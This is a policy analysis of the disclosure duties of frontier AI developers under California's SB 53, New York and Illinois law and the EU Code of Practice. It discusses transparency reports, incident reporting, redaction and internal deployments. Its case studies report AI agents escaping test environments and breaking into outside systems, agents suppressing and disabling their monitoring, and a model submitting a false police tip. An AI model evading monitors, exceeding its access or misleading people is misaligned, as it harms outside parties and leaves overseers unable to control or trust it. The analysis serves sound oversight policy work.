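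The European Commission published a template for this public summary in July 2025. It has sections for public data sets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped data, the developer must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them, with a lower requirement for small companies. This requirement is much more specific than AB 2013. A newspaper could expect to find its site on the list if it was a major source, but a blogger probably could not. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

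The European public therefore gets more information about a model's training data than about its severe risks, while the Californian public gets more about the risks. European regulators can get the architecture and parameter count that *Behold Mythos!* found missing, but the public in Europe and California generally cannot.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured what AI companies disclose. The third edition of their Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company built its main model, what the model is like and what happens after release.

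The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models were used and the effects of that use.

That fall does not reliably measure growing secrecy, because the researchers changed the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The wide gap between companies in the same year is stronger evidence. IBM's score shows that a company can satisfy nearly all of the indicators and stay in business, although a frontier developer may have more secrets that competitors want.

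For example, the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives the company the point on the indicator for disclosing how it acquires data. The report cites a passage in Anthropic's card for Claude 4 that lists public web data, non-public data from third parties, data from labeling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself.

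The training-data section of Anthropic's September 2026 card has a shorter list, which does not mention users. A reader can't tell from it whether Anthropic has stopped training on users' data or only stopped mentioning it.

SB 53 also leaves out most of the other areas where companies score poorly on the Index. A company could comply fully with the law without publishing how much computing power it used or how many people rely on its model for medical advice. The Index measures whether information is public, not whether the model is safe, so a company could earn a point for clearly describing a dangerous practice.

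### Models that stay inside the company

California does not require a transparency report for a model that a company uses only in-house. Summaries of internal risks are confidential, and only Office of Emergency Services staff with a specific need to know may read them. The public therefore might not learn that the model exists.

A company could also keep a large model for itself and sell a smaller one that it trained on the large model's output, a technique called distillation. The transparency report would then cover the smaller model. If training the smaller model took fewer than 10^26 operations, and the larger model's computation did not count toward that total, the company might not have to publish a report on either model.

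The EU's Code of Practice goes further in one respect by requiring signatories to describe in their model reports how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop other models. But developers send these reports to the AI Office rather than publish them, so Europeans are not much better informed than Californians.

Neither set of rules specifies in detail what a company should disclose about its internal models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes 15 questions for a company to answer about any model it uses for sensitive work, such as AI research, writing the company's training software or testing other models. This includes models that are also on sale, because a public model can do more damage when it has access to the company's own systems.

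| Category | What the company would disclose | Main risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones and where it outperforms them; scores on tests of AI research skill; its share of internal computing | Reveals strategy and may push competitors to race |
| Usage | Which tasks it does; how long it works without human direction; how much of its developer's training system humans check | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism |
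| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards apply; how the company tried to break them; scores on tests of misalignment and ease of monitoring | Helps attackers, or the model itself, get around the safeguards |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits; rules for staff; planned responses to worrying behavior; how it reviews its practices; who has access | Exposes weak internal procedures |

For most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a general account and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts under confidentiality. Some information, such as how a new model relates to older ones, could be published after a short delay. They concede that this approach cannot fully protect a company's reputation, since a regulator might still find its practices inadequate. That risk seems a weak reason for secrecy, because regulators are supposed to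 identify inadequate practices.

A company that will not answer all 15 questions should start with four. It should disclose which worrying behaviors it monitors and how it would respond, how the model's abilities differ from those of public models, which safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. This last figure would be especially useful because outsiders could follow it over time. If it fell from 90% to 20% in a year, the company would be handing much of the work of building new models to existing ones with little checking.

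OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra answers some of these questions in a section on internal deployment. The company encrypts copies of the model and monitors all work in which the model uses tools. The monitoring system can alert staff, who can stop the work. Astra models had to pass alignment tests before internal use and went through a period of restricted access. OpenAI paused work that did not meet these rules. But the section does not give a figure for human review or list the tasks staff use the model for.

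OpenAI published the section when it released Astra, after its staff had started using the model. Its earlier post, *Path to Astra*, had described some of the risks and the company's preparations, but that was also voluntary. Charnock and colleagues prefer a standalone report to a section in a system card because a card appears only when a company releases a model, and it may leave out internal work that did not contribute to that release. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. This timetable resembles California's default schedule for confidential summaries, so a company could save some effort by editing those summaries for publication.

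Charnock and colleagues note METR's concern that companies might examine their own practices less closely if they had to publish what they found. A company might also point to a competitor's weaker safeguards as proof that its own are good enough. The first problem is harder to solve, because a regulator can't demand the results of a test that nobody ran. A rule specifying which tests to run would help, but SB 53 leaves that choice to the developer.

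Outsiders would also struggle to check the reports. A company's published framework describes its general procedures, so it contains little that could contradict a false claim about a particular model. Charnock and colleagues may therefore be too optimistic in thinking that companies have little incentive to mislead because regulators can later use this written record against them.

Direct access gives outsiders better evidence. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities that he could hardly have found by reading a summary. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal risks across several companies. They did so voluntarily, and SB 53 does not require them to grant such access again.

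## What must be disclosed when a new risk is discovered

A transparency report records what a developer knew about a model when deploying it. Developers often learn more later from their own tests, outside researchers or an accident. What they must then disclose depends mainly on whether the model is already deployed and whether it has hurt anyone.

| Situation | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
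|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk found before release | Public summary when the developer deploys the model | Same | Same | Report to the AI Office by the time of release |
| Risk found after release, no harm | No specific duty | No specific duty, unless the state writes new rules | No specific duty | Updated report to the AI Office |
| Incident | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Report to the new AI office within 72 hours | Report to the emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
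| What the public learns of an incident | Anonymized annual summary, from January 1, 2027 | Anonymized annual summary, from January 1, 2028 | Anonymized annual summary, by January 1, 2029 | Nothing by default |

The New York and Illinois duties begin on January 1, 2027. The EU entries describe developers that have signed the Code of Practice.

### A risk found before release

Suppose a large frontier developer runs the tests in its safety framework and finds that a new model can help a novice make a chemical weapon. All three states require the developer to summarize that result in the transparency report. The deadline depends on the release date, so a developer that finds the danger in March and deploys the model in September can wait six months to tell the public, and one that shelves the model never has to.

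That is reasonable as long as nobody uses the model, since a model on a locked server endangers few people unless someone steals it. It is less reasonable if the developer's staff use the model every day. In that case only the state learns of the risk, through confidential summaries of internal use that the developer normally files every quarter. A company that finds a risk just after filing one summary can wait three months to report it in the next. California collects these summaries through the same online portal as incident reports, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

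### A risk found after release, before it does harm

The largest gap in the state laws concerns a danger that a developer discovers in a model people are already using. Imagine that a large developer releases a model in March, after its tests suggest that the model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent. In May, a researcher shows the company a way of wording requests that gets usable instructions. Nobody has yet used the method to hurt anyone. The California Legislature created six duties that might seem to apply:

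1. **Transparency report.** The company must publish one when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. This model has not changed, so the March report can stay on the website with its reassuring result.
2. **Incident report.** Apart from one category, which covers models that deceive their developers, a critical safety incident requires actual harm. A researcher's demonstration is not an incident.
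3. **24-hour alert.** The company must alert an authority when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Without an incident there is no duty to alert anyone, however close the danger.
4. **Internal-use summary.** This covers risks from the company's own use of the model, and here the danger comes from customers.
5. **Safety framework.** The company must publish any material modification to its framework. But a framework describes general procedures, and the company can keep the same procedures after the discovery.
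6. **Ban on misleading statements.** The company would break the law if it claimed in June that the model could not help make a nerve agent. Its March statement was reasonable when it made it, and the law exempts such statements.

The company can therefore keep the discovery to itself without breaking any of these rules, unless its own framework promises disclosure. A prosecutor could argue that a company repeats an old statement every day the statement stays online. That reading would stretch the text, which exempts a statement that "was made in good faith", and no court has ruled on it.

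The state could still hear about the nerve-agent problem from an employee. Under California law, staff responsible for managing these risks can tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and frontier developers may not silence or punish them for it. But these reports are also exempt from public-records requests, so the model's users might not learn of the problem even if the state does.

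New York and Illinois copied the six duties, so their laws have the same gap. New York's new AI office may be able to close it by regulation. The New York State Senate's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the office consider further publication requirements and gives "post-critical safety incident information" as one example. The list of examples is open-ended, so a rule on dangers that have not yet caused an incident also seems possible.

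The annual audits in Illinois are unlikely to help. The state legislature told auditors to check compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, and a company could fully comply with that section without disclosing the nerve-agent problem.

In the EU, a developer that has signed the Code of Practice must update its model report if it has reason to believe its earlier conclusion about the risk no longer holds. The update goes to the AI Office, so European regulators should learn of the problem, but the public might not.

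Frequent releases make the gap smaller. Anthropic, for example, released its next model ten weeks after the one described in its September 2026 system card. At that pace, readers may get new information within a few months. But a new card doesn't have to correct what the company said about an older model that customers still use. And a company that stops releasing models because it has found something alarming no longer has to publish transparency reports, so the law may require the least from it at a time when outsiders especially want information.

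### What counts as an incident, and when the clock starts

All three states define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized access or changes to them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

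Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, for example, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until it led to an injury. By then the thieves could have made any number of copies. By contrast, the EU's Code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a developer must report within five days.

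The states also start their deadlines at different moments. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident, while Illinois gives it 72 hours from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Suppose engineers find strong signs on a Monday that a model has deceived its monitors, and the company takes two weeks to confirm it. In Illinois, the report would be due by Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it finished investigating, which would give it about a month in total.

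In New York, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred "or" within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that it did. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists both starting points in its account of the law that takes effect in January. The sensible reading is that the earlier one counts, because otherwise a company could delay its report by delaying its conclusion. But a company could argue that the text lets it choose. Illinois avoided that argument by leaving out the determination as a starting point.

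The EU's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A signatory of the Code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Developers that have not signed must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the AI Act.

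In the American states, a developer's report covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A report written within 72 hours will often contain mistakes. The developer may amend it after learning more, but these sections do not require updates or corrections.

California may also let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of its own, if the Office of Emergency Services designates one that is at least as strict. The federal standard would not have to require developers to send reports to California. New York has a similar provision but would still require developers to send the state a copy of their reports.

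### What the public learns about incidents

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The California Legislature wrote in the law that it did so because releasing some details might endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor would receive the contents instead, possibly with trade secrets removed. The statute allows but does not require officials to pass the reports on, and they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

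The public's main official source will be the anonymized annual summary from California's Office of Emergency Services, which must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The law requires the office to send this summary to the Legislature and the governor but does not require the office to publish it. The public-records exemption covers individual incident reports and does not mention the annual summary, so anyone should be able to request a copy. New York and Illinois have similar wording, but their summaries must also include any recommended changes to the law.

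Because California's summary is annual, a warning about an incident in February 2027 might not appear in it until 2028. It is also hard to keep companies anonymous when the law covers so few of them. If the summary lists one incident in which a model escaped its developer's control, many readers will guess which company was responsible. Officials who want to prevent that may describe the incident so vaguely that readers learn almost nothing.

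Even a bare count could be useful. If the first summary lists no incidents for 2026, the public will know that the state did not include any of that year's widely reported AI break-ins among the critical safety incidents it reviewed.

### The cases of 2026

In 2026 AI companies disclosed several events in which their models acted against outside organizations. California's law was in force throughout, but New York's and Illinois's were not.

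| Case | Event | Discovery | Publication | Did a frontier AI law compel publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July, over about two and a half days | By July 21 | July 21; full report August 26 | No |
| Anthropic models break into outside systems during tests | Before each disclosure | Before each disclosure | Four incidents, disclosed from July 30 to September 9 | No |
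| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | Within about two months | October 9 | No |

A disclosure deadline that runs from discovery does little when a company overlooks evidence it already has. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) and published a long technical report about five weeks later. By then it was clear that OpenAI had missed several signs, weeks before the breach, that its models were getting out of their test environments (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

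California's frontier AI law did not cover the hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The agents reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face, but the harm fell far short of the 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage set out in the law's definitions, and nobody reported a physical injury.

The deception category comes closest to applying. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, and arguably had not designed the test to make them deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests might not apply. But getting through a technical barrier is not necessarily deception, and the behavior would also have to show materially increased catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue either side, but if the category did apply, OpenAI would have had to report confidentially to the state within 15 days, but not to tell the public.

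An OpenAI disclosure from early October fits the deception category better. The company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to a complaint California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed in November. This happened outside a test. OpenAI had to report the incident to the state if it concluded that the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

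Bonta's complaint also suggests how much voluntary disclosure can leave out. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested these figures, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has this problem and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

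The lawsuit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which is consistent with Pho's account of a gap in SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now considers the narrower law a mistake. After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

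Other companies disclosed incidents after OpenAI did, as ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These incidents probably fell outside California's definition for the same reasons as OpenAI's. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment, which makes the deception category harder to apply.

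The timing suggests that one company's disclosure can lead others to disclose too. OpenAI's announcement gave its competitors a reason to check their own test environments, and it may also have made an embarrassing admission less damaging. The state's confidential system could prompt such checks only if officials warned the other companies.

The false police tip did much less damage, but it shows another omission in the laws. In July, one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. On October 9, Anthropic described this and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting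 and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

No frontier AI law set a deadline for telling the police, because nobody was injured and a false tip is not a catastrophic risk. Haiku may not be large enough to count as a frontier model, in which case California only encourages incident reports. Under the three state laws, incident reports go to government offices, and developers do not have to notify the organization their model affected. Hugging Face needed to know about the break-in to secure its systems, and the Philadelphia police needed to know before a detective spent a week on a fictional lead.

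Other laws may fill part of this gap. Data-breach laws, for example, often require a company to notify people whose personal information was taken. In Europe, OpenAI's break-in could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, which would require a report to the AI Office within five days. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, so it is uncertain whether this duty applied. Even if it did, the report would not have been public.

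### Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports

Developers can tell the public about dangers found after release by publishing on a fixed schedule. Anthropic (2026) introduced this in version 3.0 of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the company's models as they stand on the day of publication, whereas a system card concentrates on the model it accompanies. It explains how the models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the current safeguards fit together, and gives an overall judgment of the risk.

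In the nerve-agent example, a company with this policy would have to take account of the May discovery in its next report, even if it had released nothing new. The wait could still be up to six months. Anthropic could also stop publishing the reports, because the policy is voluntary.

Anthropic removes some information from the public version. It requires outside review only in certain circumstances, in which case reviewers see a version with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. When it introduced the policy, Anthropic said its models did not yet require this review, though it was already running trials.

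The August 2026 report shows why outside review is valuable. It was partly about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster research leaves less time to find and fix dangers in each new model. METR reviewed the report and concluded in November that it understated the speedup.

METR also published a study that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic provided internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

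Ordinary readers of the August report could not have found this problem, because the evidence was inside the company. Much of it is still not public, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public can therefore read METR's conclusion but cannot check much of the evidence behind it.

Measuring how much AI contributes to research is difficult, and the rate was changing quickly, so METR's finding does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. But the correction took about three months and depended on Anthropic's willingness to share its data. The August figure would probably have gone unchallenged under a law that required periodic reports but not outside access.

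### Publishing at once or waiting for a fix

Companies have a good argument for some delay. If a developer announced how to get nerve-agent instructions from its model before it had blocked the method, it would help people who want to make nerve agents. Early accounts are also often wrong. And a company that must publish every worrying result immediately may look for fewer of them.

Security researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and gives the maker time to fix it before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45. Both will generally publish even if the maker has not fixed the flaw, because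 makers without a deadline have often left customers exposed for months.

The comparison supports a short delay before disclosing some AI risks. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can block a newly found jailbreak for all customers at once, without waiting for them to install an update, so a few days or weeks may be enough.

The case for delaying disclosure until a fix is ready is much weaker when no fix exists. A software flaw is usually a specific mistake that an engineer can correct, but a model's tendency to deceive its monitors may have no known remedy, and a developer might wait years for one. If a model's weights are public, people who have downloaded them can keep using the old version whatever the developer does, so delaying disclosure until an update is ready would not remove the danger. But publishing the dangerous method would help attackers for as long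 as those copies exist.

Coordinated disclosure of software flaws also depends on an independent researcher who can publish the flaw if the maker does nothing. AI developers find many dangers in their own private tests, so outsiders don't know about them and can't publish them. A legal deadline would have to put pressure on developers instead.

The best compromise is to announce early that a risk exists but hold back the details of how to exploit it. Project Zero began a trial of this in July 2025. About a week after it reports a flaw, it names the affected product and the date its deadline expires, but withholds the technical details. An AI developer could similarly announce within days that a deployed model is more dangerous than its transparency report suggested, and name the general kind of risk. It could then publish a fuller account once the problem was fixed or a set period had passed,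 whichever came first.

Even a short notice alerts attackers that a weakness exists. For most risks the harm from this seems small, since people already search popular models for weaknesses and the notice would not show them where to look. The harm could be greater for risks involving biological weapons, and in those cases a regulator might reasonably allow the developer to tell only the government at first. Disclosure was much easier to justify for the Hugging Face break-in, because the attackers were OpenAI's own agents and the news gave other companies an immediate reason to check their test environments.

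## What counts as publication, and what may be withheld

A company can publish a document on time but put it where few people will find it, or remove the passages readers most need. The state laws cover placement in a single phrase and redaction in a short set of rules.

### "Clearly and conspicuously"

California, New York and Illinois all require a developer to "clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety framework and transparency reports on its website, but none of their legislatures defined the phrase. A court would probably turn to older consumer and privacy laws that use similar words.

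The closest comparable law is the California Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003, which is in the same division of the state's Business and Professions Code as SB 53. It requires commercial websites that collect personal information to "conspicuously post" a privacy policy. The act lets a company do this by putting the policy on its homepage, by using a homepage link that contains the word "privacy" and stands out from the surrounding text, or by using any other link that a reasonable person would notice.

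Some laws are more specific. A California act of 2010 requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose what they do about slavery in their supply chains and to link to the disclosure from their homepage. The state's main consumer privacy law specifies the wording of one link, "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information". The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asks both whether a disclosure is difficult to miss and whether ordinary consumers can easily understand it.

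A prosecutor could cite these precedents to argue that "conspicuously" already had a meaning in California when legislators wrote SB 53, so a reasonable visitor to the company's website must be able to notice the framework. The company could reply that they show that legislators know how to require a homepage link and chose not to in SB 53. Both points seem right. SB 53 probably doesn't require a homepage link, but a page that people can reach only if they already know its address would fail any of these tests. A footer link labeled "AI safety framework" would probably pass, while a link labeled "Resources" that opens a list of eighty documents probably would not.

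### One page or many

No frontier AI law requires a company to keep its safety documents together on a dedicated page. The laws in California and New York may not even require everything to be on the company's website. When a company makes a major change to its framework, it must publish a justification "clearly and conspicuously", but that provision doesn't mention a website, so a company could argue that a social media post is enough. The Illinois General Assembly closed this gap by adding "on its website".

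Some companies have built a central page anyway. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, describes both of the company's safety frameworks and explains what its system cards and Risk Reports contain. But Anthropic organized the hub around voluntary commitments, not legal duties, and refers readers to a separate Trust Center for regulatory compliance and to two research blogs for work on emerging risks. To learn what was public about the risks of Anthropic's models in autumn 2026, a reader also needed the September system card, the August Risk Report, several posts about incidents, and METR's reviews on METR's own website.

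The main advantage of a single page is that readers can see what is missing. If a company lists every model in a table with a column for each required document, a blank cell is obvious. When the documents are spread over blogs and portals, a reader who can't find one doesn't know whether the company failed to publish it or put it somewhere else. Outsiders can also check one page for changes much more easily than ten. But an incomplete or outdated page may convince readers that they have seen everything.

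States could get most of this benefit at little expense. New York and Illinois could link to each company's documents in their public lists of large developers. New York's AI office could also propose a dedicated page, since the Legislature gave it the power to consider new publication requirements.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer reports its test results on nerve agents in a footnote on page 190 of a system card. California treats a developer as compliant if it publishes the required information "as part of a larger document", so the footnote is probably enough. A prosecutor could argue that this rule covers only which document may contain the information, and that the card must still be easy to find. That requirement would help readers find the card but not the footnote.

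The rule on larger documents applies only to transparency reports, so a company cannot rely on it to publish its safety framework inside another document.

In the second case, Anthropic posted its Frontier Compliance Framework in an online viewer. A reader complained in early 2026 that visitors could not easily download the document or copy text from it, and that the pages seemed to be images. An AI model found the underlying PDF in the page's network traffic. Anthropic may have changed the viewer since.

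Anyone could open that page, so Anthropic had probably published the framework in the legal sense. The law doesn't mention copying or downloading. But blind people who use screen readers can't read images without accompanying text, which makes it harder to call the publication clear. A journalist also can't search the text for "biological" or paste a sentence into an article, and saving a copy to compare with a later version is harder.

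A page that requires registration is more likely to break the law. None of the three states addresses registration, but a document that people must sign up to see is hard to describe as conspicuous. If the company approves each reader, it is sharing the document privately, because it can turn away a critic. A free account that anyone can open is closer to publication, but search engines usually can't index what is behind a login. Visitors must also identify themselves, which an employee who wanted to check the company's promises before reporting a violation would have good reason to avoid.

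### Machine-readable summaries in Illinois

Illinois requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Wilson Sonsini notes that neither California nor New York has such a rule. The Illinois rule should apply from January 1, 2027, along with the requirement to publish the reports.

The Illinois act doesn't define "machine-readable". A federal law on government data defines it as a format that a computer can easily process without human help and without losing meaning. A spreadsheet or a file of labeled fields would meet that definition, but a scanned page would not. An ordinary PDF is a doubtful case, because software can extract the words but often scrambles tables, so that a score ends up next to the wrong test.

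A useful file might have fields for the model's name, the kind of risk, the test, the danger threshold, the score, the date and the name of any outside evaluator. A researcher could then write a program that collects these files from every developer and shows, for example, when a company has raised a threshold between models or dropped a test on which its last model did badly. AI models can now extract much of this from a long PDF, so the format saves less work than it would have a few years ago, but a missing score is still easier to notice as an empty field than in a long chapter.

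However, Illinois does not specify any fields. A file containing one field and the sentence "We tested the model and the risk is acceptable" would be machine-readable, and five companies could use five incompatible sets of labels. By contrast, the US Securities and Exchange Commission makes public companies tag the figures in their accounts with labels from a common list, so a program can compare thousands of companies. A common list for AI developers would help outsiders check a company's claims against one another, but they would need tests of the model to find out whether the claims are true.

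Illinois also limits how far a developer can rely on its system card. It copied California's rule on larger documents but applied it only to the content of a transparency report, not to the format of the summaries. A developer that publishes its card as a PDF will therefore probably need to post a data file with it.

Software companies have also proposed common formats. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox et al., 2025), by a team at the software company Red Hat, points out that developers structure their system documentation differently, which makes products hard to compare. It calls for more standardized system cards and a move toward machine-readable content.

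The proposal's main new idea is to give each known AI safety hazard an identification number. Security researchers already identify software flaws this way, using shared CVE numbers. If someone found a way to get dangerous instructions out of a model, the hazard would get a number, and the model's system card would list that number and any fix. A hospital that uses ten AI products could then check automatically whether any of them still had the problem.

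This kind of card would change as people discovered new hazards, so it could also help with dangers found after a model's release, which state laws largely miss. It works better for specific flaws than for general tendencies, such as deceiving monitors, which are harder to describe as a single numbered hazard.

### What a developer may redact

All three states let a developer redact a document that it publishes under these laws, but only where this is necessary for one of five purposes:

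- to protect the developer's trade secrets;
- to protect the developer's cybersecurity;
- to protect public safety;
- to protect the national security of the United States;
- to comply with federal or state law.

Avoiding embarrassment is not one of the permitted reasons for withholding information. In California, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. This definition easily covers a new training method but usually not a bad safety test result, though a company could argue that competitors would learn something from the result.

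The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. Suppose a company removes two paragraphs on how its filters detect questions about toxins. It could satisfy the rule by writing in their place that the paragraphs described the filters and would help people evade them. A notice on the first page that "some confidential information has been removed" probably would not be enough, because readers couldn't tell what kind of information was missing from each place.

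The developer must also keep the redacted information for five years but doesn't have to send it to anyone. California's attorney general could demand it in an investigation, but would first need some reason to suspect the redaction was improper. New York's AI office may consider requiring companies to send in their frameworks, and it could ask for unredacted copies.

These rules apply only to text that a company wrote and then removed. A transparency report needs only summaries, so a company that wants to keep a test score private can leave it out of the summary without marking or explaining the omission. The redaction rules therefore matter more for safety frameworks, because the company must publish the framework itself.

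They will also matter for audit reports in Illinois, where auditors will be able to see unredacted versions of everything a company publishes under the act. The company may require auditors to read these versions on its premises and forbid them to take notes. It then sends the state a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and the same limits apply if officials ask to see the report. Yet the act also exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" state officials from public-records requests. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, but gave them no clear right to do so.

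### The European Union's conditional summaries

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice normally send the AI Office unredacted documents. They must publish summaries only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The Code waives this requirement for models that are at least as safe as ones that have already been through the full process.

The developer first judges what is necessary. It could argue that the AI Office can assess the risk by itself, and that publication is therefore almost never necessary. The better reading is that publication is necessary whenever outsiders could contribute something the AI Office can't, such as an independent check of a test method or a hospital's preparations for a new kind of poisoning. If the Commission doesn't adopt that reading, the condition could leave developers with very little duty to publish.

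| | California and New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer publish? | Yes | Yes | Only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| Required format | None | Machine-readable risk summaries | None |
| Grounds for removing information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
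| Must the developer explain removals to readers? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who routinely sees the removed information? | Nobody outside the company | The auditor, from 2028 | The AI Office |

"Sensitive commercial information" is broader than "trade secrets", so a European summary can leave out more than a Californian document can. But European officials see the information left out of the summary, while California's officials usually see the same redacted document as the public.

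### The argument for withholding

Companies have a serious argument for keeping some evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them share evidence and conclusions. METR's team now has access similar to an employee's.

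This justifies withholding evidence only if the details are useful to attackers or rivals, the public loses little by not seeing them, and a regulator or auditor sees them instead. A good test case is METR's heavily redacted assessment, published in November 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. State redaction rules did not apply, because no law required the assessment.

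**Would the details help attackers or rivals?** Anthropic says it made the redactions because the evidence could speed up other developers, which is plausible. For instance, evidence of which research tasks AI speeds up most would show a competitor where to invest. Faster competitors would also be a safety problem if, as many researchers believe, AI is already advancing too quickly. But only people who have seen the evidence can judge how much it would help a rival, so the claim is hard to check.

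Keeping information from rivals can also make safety worse. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that AI companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because legal and social barriers mean they can rarely exchange detailed information in private. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, says researchers at AI companies read other companies' system cards and risk reports but often find too little detail to be useful. A company could meet this objection by withholding information that speeds up research and publishing how it monitors its models, where the two can be separated.

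Few members of the public would read METR's raw evidence if it were published, but outside scientists would, and they have less to gain than company employees from fast development. Cotra adds that published evidence lets outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it investigated carefully or went easy on the company.

That matters here because METR's conclusion was a judgment call, and another expert might have read the same evidence differently. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Cotra thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report could interpret the findings about as well as she could, even though METR had not published everything behind it. Readers of the November assessment cannot interpret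 its evidence as well as METR could, because they cannot see the redacted parts.

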